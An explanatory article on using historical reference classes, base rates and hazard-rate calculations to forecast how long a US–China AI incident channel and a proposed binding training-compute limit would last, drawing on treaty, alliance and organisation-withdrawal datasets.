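# Combining several historical reference classes to forecast how long an AI agreement will last

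## How can past agreements be used to forecast an AI agreement?

To forecast how long a new agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) will last, forecasters can collect earlier agreements that resemble it, count how many survived, and start from that count. Many past agreements between states ended early because a party withdrew, a new leader lost interest, or the subject stopped mattering. Existing AI agreements offer little help, since there are few of them and nearly all are too young to have shown whether they last. Arms control treaties, environmental treaties, export control arrangements and non-binding pledges have a much longer history.

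### The outside view

Forecasters call this approach the outside view. They start from base rates and then consider the details of the case. A reference class is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the current one, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. In an invented example, 30 of 50 earlier agreements of some kind were still in force after ten years. The base rate of ten-year survival is then 60%, so someone who knows nothing else about a new agreement of that kind should give it roughly a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

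People more naturally take the inside view, which reasons from particulars such as who signed, what they want and how warmly they spoke. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate the gap between this and the outside view with a failure of his own. He once belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision making, and its members all guessed that they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given his own two-year guess a few minutes earlier, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

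People who follow a summit closely often make the mistake of forecasting from what they know about it, without counting what happened to the promises from earlier summits. The outside view starts with the base rate from those earlier promises, then uses knowledge of the current summit to adjust the forecast up or down.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

A survival percentage means little without a length of time attached, so forecasters often work with the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agreement still in force ends within the next year. Take 100 imaginary agreements with a constant hazard of 5%. Five end in the first year, which leaves 95. In the second year 5% of those 95 end, or 4.75 on average, which leaves about 90. If h is the hazard, the share still in force after t years is

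S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With h = 0.05, S(t) is 0.77 after five years and 0.60 after ten, so even a small yearly risk ends about four in ten agreements within a decade. Plotting S(t) against time gives a survival curve, which shows the share of agreements still in force after each number of years. The table shows two points on the curve for each of several invented hazards.

| Yearly hazard (invented) | In force after 5 years | In force after 10 years |
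|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

The formula also works in reverse. If 60% of a class lasted ten years, the implied constant hazard is 1 − 0.60^(1/10), or about 5% a year. This conversion helps compare historical records that cover different lengths of time. For example, 77% survival over five years and 60% over ten both imply a hazard of about 5% a year.

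The hazard may vary from year to year. An agreement may be most fragile in its first year, before officials have built any routine around it, or in a year when a new government takes office. The forecaster then multiplies the yearly survival chances together. If the hazard is 20% in the first year and 3% in every later year, about 61% of agreements reach year ten, almost the same as with a steady 5% hazard, but only 71% reach year five, compared with 77%. An agreement that survives its first year has a 76% chance of reaching its tenth when the hazard is higher in the first year, and a 63% chance when it is steady.

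### Treaties and political commitments

The word "agreement" covers two legally different things. One is a treaty, which binds its parties under international law. Representatives first sign the text, which usually signals only that their state intends to join. The state becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty, giving formal consent after any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. The wait for ratification can be very long. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. To leave a treaty, a party normally gives notice under a withdrawal clause, often six months or a year ahead, and its obligations continue until the notice period ends.

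A political commitment is a non-binding pledge between governments, also called soft law. Leaders can make one in an afternoon by issuing a statement, without a vote in the legislature. A government can leave just as easily, by no longer taking part, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Forecasters therefore have more trouble dating the end of a pledge than a treaty withdrawal, since participation can decline for years before people agree that the pledge is over.

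### First running case: the US–China AI incident channel

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the same two items but calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews printed both versions in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the Americans promised "by" November 2026 and the Chinese "in" November.

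This is a political commitment, and the two governments announced nothing that either would have to ratify. Hours before the White House released its text, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The release did not change the legal position.

The commitment also contains few specifics. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due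 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Lack of time may explain some of this. A person involved on the Chinese side told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specifics in November. The account's post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), lists what they still had to settle, including how quickly a side must report an incident and what should happen if it doesn't.

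Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable. This inside-view argument may well be right about the intention, but it doesn't show how often such efforts succeed.

The channel was apparently still not running by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two countries were setting it up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the dialogue would also cover sharing testing methods.

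The dialogue has met only in a loose sense. China Daily reported on 21 September that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). This probably explains why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange.

It is more doubtful whether the session promised for November took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting, China's foreign ministry suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to advance the dialogue. But the Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to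 steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as due that month. There seems to have been no public sign of a session by early December.

According to the American account, Trump and Xi also reached a separate understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it mentioned neither military use nor an agreement. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen,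 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). One side's spoken report of a conversation is about the weakest form of political commitment, so the running case is only the incident channel, which both governments have confirmed in writing.

### Second running case: a binding limit on training compute

The second agreement is only a proposal. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes limiting the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. They want to delay AI much smarter than humans until developers can build it safely. They measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Their agreement would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, require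 approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling. Verification would rely on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement.

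The running case is a reduced version of this plan. It is a binding treaty between only the United States and China, and it keeps the thresholds and chip monitoring. It leaves out the restrictions on AI research and the worldwide membership that Scher and colleagues also want. The limited membership matters for the treaty's survival, because they expect that without global enforcement the next closest country would overtake the United States and China, probably within a couple of years. Better algorithms would add to the strain by letting developers build more capable models with the same compute.

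Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing. It was still missing a year later, when Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### One question, several classes

For both cases, we forecast whether the agreement will still operate after five years and after ten. For the channel, we count from the announcement, so the dates are September 2031 and September 2036. A channel that the two governments never switch on counts as a failure. For the compute limit, we count from the day the treaty enters into force, and the forecast is conditional on that happening. Someone who doubts that the two governments would ever sign the treaty could still expect it to last once it was in force.

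A forecaster now needs a reference class and has too many to choose from, because each agreement fits several. The channel is a crisis hotline, which Berkowitz notes some have likened to the Cold War "red telephone". It is also a non-binding pledge, an understanding between the United States and China, and the product of a meeting between two particular leaders. The compute limit resembles arms control between rivals, but it also resembles environmental treaties, which cap what private firms may do, and export controls, which depend on tracking goods through a supply chain.

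Different classes lead to different forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that hotlines have a yearly hazard of 3% and understandings between American and Chinese leaders have one of 15%. The channel's chance of reaching September 2036 is then 74% if the forecaster counts it as a hotline and 20% if the forecaster counts it as a leaders' understanding. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class to agreements that share every relevant feature doesn't solve it, because there is no earlier US–China AI incident channel to count. The real rates also differ between kinds of agreement, so any forecast for either case requires deciding how much each kind should count.

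## What counts as an agreement lasting?

Before counting how many past agreements lasted, a forecaster has to choose which of four outcomes counts as lasting. Formal survival means that an agreement remains legally or politically in force. Continued participation means that the parties still carry out its routine business, such as attending meetings, exchanging data or answering a hotline. Compliance means that they do what the agreement requires. Effectiveness means that the agreement changes behaviour or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it.

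An agreement can do well on one of these and badly on another. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, stayed in force for three years after Russia suspended its participation. An agreement can also have high compliance and little effect, or the reverse. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, but whalers changed almost nothing. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so actual compliance was lower.) By contrast, most drivers break speed limits, but they probably drive more slowly than they would with no limit. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the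 share of motorists going above 80 miles an hour soon rose from 2% to 5%.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its parties. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet offensive biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. Seven or eight of these were reserve plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the military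 had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

American and British officials learned much of this from a defector in 1989, and in 1990 and 1991 they pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and Russia then promised to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this had collapsed by 1996. According to Leitenberg, the three main military sites were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and nobody outside Russia knew whether or when the programme had ended.

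None of this ended the treaty. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Russia inherited the Soviet Union's membership. Western officials still have doubts about Russia's compliance. The convention's members are due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's notice *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The next full review conference is expected in 2027, according to CBW Events (2026), which follows these negotiations.

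The Biological Weapons Convention's effectiveness is harder to judge. The United States had announced the end of its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, so the treaty can't explain that decision, although it may have helped later presidents stick to it. The treaty may also have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, but nobody can check this without guessing what those countries would have done otherwise.

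| Outcome | The convention in 1990, after 15 years |
|---|---|
| Formal survival | Success: still in force |
| Continued participation | Success: the Soviet Union was still a party |
| Compliance | Failure: a major party had broken it from the start |
| Effectiveness | Unclear |

The same treaty therefore goes into a reference class either as a success of more than fifty years or as a failure from its first day. A training-compute limit could also be counted either way if one side ran a secret data centre. Large-scale cheating should be harder to hide under the compute limit, though, because it would come with chip monitoring, whereas the final American–Soviet text of the convention left out the on-site inspections that Britain had proposed.

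### Ways of ending

Agreements also end in different ways. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) tracked 304 bilateral military alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 through the end of 2001.

| What happened | Alliances | Share of all 304 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation: a member broke a major term or left early | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation: new main obligations replaced the old | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
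| Fulfilment: the alliance reached its scheduled end | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
| No ending observed | 44 | 15% | – |

The label "fulfilment" is slightly too positive, because it covers both alliances that had served their purpose and ones that a disappointed member allowed to expire. Even so, no member broke a promise by ending an alliance in these ways. Renegotiation isn't clearly a failure either. The new pact was weaker than the old one in 39 of the 75 cases, which implies that it was stronger in almost half.

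Counting every ending as a failure gives these alliances a failure rate of 86%, while counting only violations gives 34%. The first figure is a biased measure of whether governments keep their word, because it counts agreements that reached their end date as failures. The fulfilled alliances were on average the shortest-lived, shorter even than the violated ones, so duration alone is weak evidence of reliability.

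A treaty can legally end in many ways. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* lists withdrawal, replacement by a later treaty, completion of everything the parties promised, and disuse. If one party withdraws from a treaty between two states, the treaty ends for both, but a treaty with many members normally continues without the one that left. Whether anyone has withdrawn and whether the treaty is still in force are therefore separate questions for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the same question for a US–China compute limit. A withdrawal can also be disputed. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General refused to accept that it could.

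How the compute limit ends would matter a lot, since most people who propose such limits want them to end once AI developers can proceed safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. None of these treaties specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, probably by raising the cap in steps. A government could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Scher and colleagues would instead make their agreement unlimited in duration and require a departing state to spend a twelve-month notice period helping others certify that it could no longer build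 dangerous AI. If the treaty followed Finke's design and ended after eight years because the danger had passed, a simple count of agreements still in force at year ten would treat it as a failure.

### Agreements that have not ended yet

Leeds and Savun recorded no ending for 44 of their alliances. Of these, 27 were still in force when the records stopped, and new alliances with the same main obligations had replaced the other 17. Statisticians call such cases right-censored because their full lifespan is unknown, as it is for nearly every AI agreement.

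Suppose governments made 50 pledges ten years ago and another 50 five years ago. Ten from each group ended within their first five years, and eight more of the older ones ended in the next five. This leaves 32 older pledges and 40 younger ones in force. Counting the younger 40 as ten-year survivors gives a survival rate of 72%, which is too high because they haven't yet reached years six to ten. Counting them as failures gives 32%, which is far too low. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each pledge only for the years it has been observed. In the first five years 80 of 100 pledges survived, and in the next five 32 of the 40 under observation did, so estimated ten-year survival is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. The method assumes that the younger pledges will fail in years six to ten at the same rate as the older ones did.

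A quicker version of the same idea divides the number of endings by the total years of observation, which gives an average hazard. Leeds and Savun's statistical models cover 289 of the alliances over 3,878 alliance-years, with one alliance-year for each year that an alliance was in force. Dividing all 260 endings by that total gives a hazard of about 6.7% a year, and dividing only the 105 violations gives about 2.7%. (Both figures are slightly too high, because the endings come from all 304 alliances.) If h is the hazard of ending in any way and v the hazard of ending in violation, and both are constant, then

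P(violation within t years) = (v / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^t]

Over ten years, roughly half of such alliances would end for any reason, and about 20% of all of them (0.40 × 0.50) would end in a broken promise. The formula reflects that an alliance can't be violated after it has ended peacefully.

Leeds and Savun model violation and renegotiation separately, using competing risks analysis. In the violation model, an alliance that ended some other way is censored from that date. This was useful because different features went with different endings. Alliances that also promised non-military cooperation had a 62% lower hazard of violation, while those with a fixed term had a 168% higher hazard of renegotiation and no clear difference in violation. Formal ratification made no detectable difference to violation either. That is mildly encouraging for a political commitment like the incident channel,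 although even the less formal alliances rested on written promises of military cooperation. These are associations, and governments that already trusted each other may have chosen the sturdier designs.

### Signed but never ratified

Some agreements fail before they start. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, Uppsala University, June 2026) uses the university's database of 128 arms control agreements to measure the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that never ratify it. It puts the gap at 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, though it notes that current UN records differ. Those records show that 21 of the nuclear weapons ban's 95 signatories, or 22%, have yet to ratify it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a gap of 100%, but only because its negotiators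 made it a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate.

The team then tested whether the design of a treaty explains the gap. They compared treaties by how many verification mechanisms they had, whether they had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether they had two parties or many. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

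This is weak evidence that design doesn't matter, because the work came out of a two-day research sprint and the gap is concentrated in a handful of treaties, which leaves little variation to explain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics is the real cause, but their database couldn't test this, and they base it on earlier literature and individual cases such as the US Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

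The gap between signing and entry into force matters because many survival statistics count from entry into force and so leave out treaties that never got that far. Those statistics suit the compute limit, whose forecast is conditional on entry into force. The chance that a signed treaty both enters into force and lasts is the chance that it enters into force multiplied by the chance that it then lasts. If each of the two governments had an independent 75% chance of ratifying, and treaties in force had a 60% chance of lasting ten years (all invented numbers), the answer would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.60, or about 34%. The incident channel has a similar gap between announcement and operation, which its forecast already includes.

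### What compliance rates mean

Scholars disagree about what a high compliance rate would show, though compliance may seem the most useful outcome to forecast. International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all states keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) are sympathetic to this view, but they treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and think nobody can verify the overall level. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to express that record as a percentage.

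Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons for the assumption. Governments lack the time to keep reassessing whether each treaty is worth obeying, so officials follow the rules by default. States also help write the treaties they join, and can refuse to join, so the terms already reflect their interests. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to vague wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to make the required changes. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise.

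Treaties can often survive deliberate breaches. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. The United States protested for years, and the Soviet government finally agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that it means much, because states choose which agreements to make. They compare this with a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestras had switched to easier pieces. She needs to know how hard the music was. The equivalent for treaties is what they call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from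 what they would have done without it.

Deeper agreements are more tempting to break, so they need stronger enforcement. In the paper's worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of trade punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The historical evidence in the paper fits this fairly well. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40%, much as both sides had planned. Most cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues consider the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, also had the most compliance problems. The nuclear treaty START I fits less well, since it required warhead cuts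 of about 40% with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody knows what it would have done without the treaty.

The selection problem can be written down. If d is the depth of an agreement, the compliance rate that researchers observe is

P(comply | signed) = Σ P(comply | d, signed) × P(d | signed)

where the sum runs over all depths. If governments mostly sign shallow agreements, those dominate the average. The invented numbers below show how far this can mislead.

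| Invented example | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Signed | 80 | 10 |
| Signed, and parties comply | 76 | 4 |
| Signed, and parties would have acted that way anyway | 72 | 0 |

Parties comply with 80 of the 90 signed agreements (89%), but with only 4 of the 10 deep ones (40%). The deep agreements are still more effective, because they change behaviour in 4 cases out of 10, compared with 4 out of 80 for the shallow ones. The compute limit would be deep, since its ceiling is below what DeepSeek used in early 2025, so in this example its forecast should start from 40%. Most governments would refuse such a treaty, but that isn't a reason to start lower, because the forecast assumes that these two have accepted it.

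Later research confirms that selection happens, but researchers disagree about how much compliance it explains. Raustiala notes that governments often put off accepting the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting ordinary international payments until they are ready to obey it. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted this rule were less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005, Jana von Stein reanalysed the question, accounting for unobserved reasons to join, and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year by comparing closely matched countries, and still found an effect. Their dispute concerns a single monetary rule, so it can't settle how much selection inflates compliance with arms control.

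### Writing the forecast question

A forecast question should name exactly one of the four outcomes, and the forecaster should score every past case on that same outcome. For the incident channel the best choice is continued participation. Formal survival is too easy, because a pledge with no end date can remain nominally in force long after officials stop answering, and outsiders may never learn enough to judge compliance or effectiveness. A workable question would be:

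> Will the US–China communication channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, be in operation on 26 September 2031, according to a public statement by either government in the previous twelve months?

For this question, both a channel for "SI incidents" (the White House's term) and a renamed successor with the same job count. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), but a military hotline alone would not count.

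If there is no news of the agreement, this question counts it as ended, even though a secret channel may still be working. The forecaster has to apply the same rule to the past cases. When Leeds and Savun found no news of an alliance, they assumed it was still in force unless it had reached a fixed end date. A survival rate based on that assumption would be too high for this question.

For the compute limit, formal survival is easier to check, because a withdrawal would normally come with public notice. The question should specify whether the treaty still counts as surviving if both governments agree to raise the cap, and whether an ending that both describe as planned counts as a failure. A separate question, with its own base rate, should cover whether either government is secretly training models above the cap.

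## What do the large treaty datasets measure?

Researchers have built several large datasets on how international agreements end, covering subjects from coffee quotas to nuclear weapons. The yearly rates they imply differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so a forecaster's base rate would depend heavily on which dataset they used. Much of the difference arises because some datasets count governments that leave agreements and others count agreements that end.

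### Governments leaving treaties

The UN Charter requires governments to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them in the UN Treaty Series. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses this register to follow 2,579 multilateral treaties (those with at least three parties) from 1945 to 2010. It counts each government's action on each treaty separately, which gives 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt classes only 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others remain bound. Many of the rest were coordinated, as when governments jointly scrap an outdated treaty. The 572 exits came from 222 treaties, so 91% of the treaties had no unilateral exits. Schmidt also found that leaving a treaty leads the remaining members to ratify 7–8% fewer later treaties with the state that left.

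Other researchers got very different totals from the same UN records. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. Helfer counted 1,547 between 1945 and 2004, according to Couveinhes Matsumoto's *La dénonciation des traités* (2022). Bang-Jensen's figure is higher partly because it covers more years. Helfer's is higher than Schmidt's 1,430 even though it stops six years earlier, so Helfer and Schmidt must have applied different rules about which treaties or actions to include.

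For the two running cases, the biggest gap is that Schmidt leaves out bilateral treaties, because the register usually doesn't show whether one party or both ended them. Schmidt also leaves out non-binding pledges and doesn't capture governments that stop complying without sending a notice. For example, the Soviet Union would count as a member of the Biological Weapons Convention throughout its secret weapons programme.

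Only two of the 222 first exits broke the treaty's rules on leaving. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China left the International Rice Commission without giving six months' notice. Schmidt suspects that orderly exits are more likely than disorderly ones to be recorded in the register. Security treaties, the category closest to an agreement to limit compute, account for only nine of the 222, too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

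A government that often leaves treaties isn't necessarily unreliable. Bang-Jensen found that the states most prone to leaving, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined, were often heavily invested in cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. One plausible reason is that these governments review their old commitments and send formal notice when they drop one, while others ignore theirs.

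### Organisations that lose members or close

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They include only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes both running cases. They found most withdrawals through a news archive, so they probably missed some little-publicised ones from obscure organisations.

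About half of the governments that left later came back. The United States gave notice in 1983 that it was leaving UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave on 31 December 2026. Whether a member that leaves and returns counts as a failure depends on the forecast question. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 members leave within ten years and half of those are back by year ten. Then 90% are members at year ten, though only 80% have been members throughout. The question proposed for the incident channel is about a single date in 2031, so a channel that closed in 2028 and reopened in 2030 would count as a success.

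Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report an estimate that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. A threat is still informative, because a given member's chance of leaving in an ordinary year is far below 10%.

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted whole organisations instead of members. She found that 218 of the 561 organisations created since 1815 (39%) had ceased to exist, a figure that Debre and Dijkstra (2020) cite in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. They then looked more closely at a sample of 150 organisations.

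| Status in 2014 | Organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still alive | 89 | 59% |
| Died with no successor | 36 | 24% |
| Gave way to a successor | 16 | 11% |
| Became part of another organisation | 9 | 6% |

If every ending counts as a failure, 41% of the organisations failed, close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's rate, but only 24% died outright. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade counts as an ending, although the World Trade Organization took over its work. The test for being alive is also lenient: an organisation needs only three members, a secretariat and a full meeting at least once every ten years. These cases are hard enough to judge that Debre and Dijkstra made 19 changes to the coding they inherited.

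### American agreements

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* uses the dataset closest to the running cases. Its unit is an agreement, and it covers 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. Only 6% are multilateral. Nyarko treats an agreement as ended when it drops off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regularly published list of U.S. agreements. In the draft version of the paper, 20% of the agreements had ended by the close of the period.

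The list omits secret agreements and non-binding pledges, and it can be slow to remove expired treaties. The nuclear treaty START I expired in December 2009 but still appeared in the 2010 edition. More seriously, as Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, the list doesn't record why an agreement ended, so withdrawals, replacements and planned expiries look the same. Agreements that everyone ignores can stay on the list indefinitely.

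*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) objects that governments design most agreements to be temporary. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided coffee exports among producing countries, had a fixed term because the producers could not have settled their shares permanently. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. A simple count would record a series of short-lived agreements, though cooperation continued for more than twenty years. Koremenos compares such endings to a patient's hospital visits ending because a broken limb has healed.

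Counting planned expiries as failures inflates the failure rate in Nyarko's data, while counting ignored agreements as still in force lowers it. Separating out the planned expiries requires reading the agreements.

Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases between 1945 and 2024 in which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation, or about two a year. Nyarko's data contain about 1,600 endings in thirty years, or roughly 50 a year. The two datasets cover different sets of agreements, so one total can't be subtracted from the other, but the large difference suggests that most of Nyarko's endings had little to do with US withdrawals. The ExitUS total comes without a count of the commitments the United States could have left, so it can't produce a hazard rate by itself.

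### Turning a count into a yearly hazard

As with Leeds and Savun's alliances, the hazard is the number of events divided by the total years of observation, called the exposure. If a dataset gives only an average length, the forecaster can still work out the exposure from it:

hazard ≈ events / (cases × average years observed)

Nyarko's draft supplies all three numbers:

1. The events are the agreements that ended. 20% of 7,966 is about 1,593.
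2. The average agreement was in force for 15.26 years during the period, so the exposure is 7,966 × 15.26, or about 121,600 agreement-years.
3. Dividing 1,593 by 121,600 gives a hazard of about 1.3% a year.

The number of rows in Nyarko's dataset provides a check on this. The dataset has one row for each agreement in each year, 129,518 in all, or 16.26 per agreement. That is exactly one more than the average life in years, as expected, because an agreement that runs from 1990 to 1995 lasts five years but has six rows. Dividing by rows instead of years gives 1.2%, which is nearly the same result.

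Some shortcuts greatly overstate the annual rate at which agreements end. Dividing 1 by the average observed life of 15.26 years gives 6.6%, about five times too high, because four-fifths of the agreements were still running when observation stopped. Dividing 1 by 7.3 years, the average life Nyarko reports for agreements that ended, gives almost 14%. The conversion formula for survival percentages, 1 − 0.80^(1/15.26), gives 1.5%, which is much closer but slightly off because it assumes that Nyarko followed every agreement for the same length of time.

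At a constant hazard of 1.3% a year, 94% of agreements last five years and 88% last ten. The real hazard was probably higher in the early years. The agreements that ended lasted only 7.3 years on average, but with a constant hazard and an observation period of up to thirty years, they would have averaged roughly ten. Many of them may have had terms of just a few years. The true five-year survival rate is therefore probably a little below 94%.

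The other datasets don't include exposure, so the forecaster has to assume it. If the average membership lasted 25 years within the period, Schmidt's 74,255 ratifications would amount to about 1.9 million membership-years, and the 572 unilateral exits would imply a hazard of 0.03% a year. Assuming 15 years gives 0.05% and assuming 35 gives 0.02%, so the rate is tiny under all three assumptions. Assuming the 561 organisations existed for 40 years on average, their hazard was about 1% a year.

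To calculate a hazard from the 387 withdrawals from organisations, the forecaster would need the number of memberships in each year. With an invented average of 5,000 memberships, the annual hazard would be 0.07%.

### Treaties and executive agreements

About 95% of Nyarko's agreements are executive agreements, which are binding international agreements that an American president can make without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires. They usually rest on a law passed by ordinary majorities in Congress, often years earlier. International law treats the two forms alike, but the paper's main finding is that treaties last longer.

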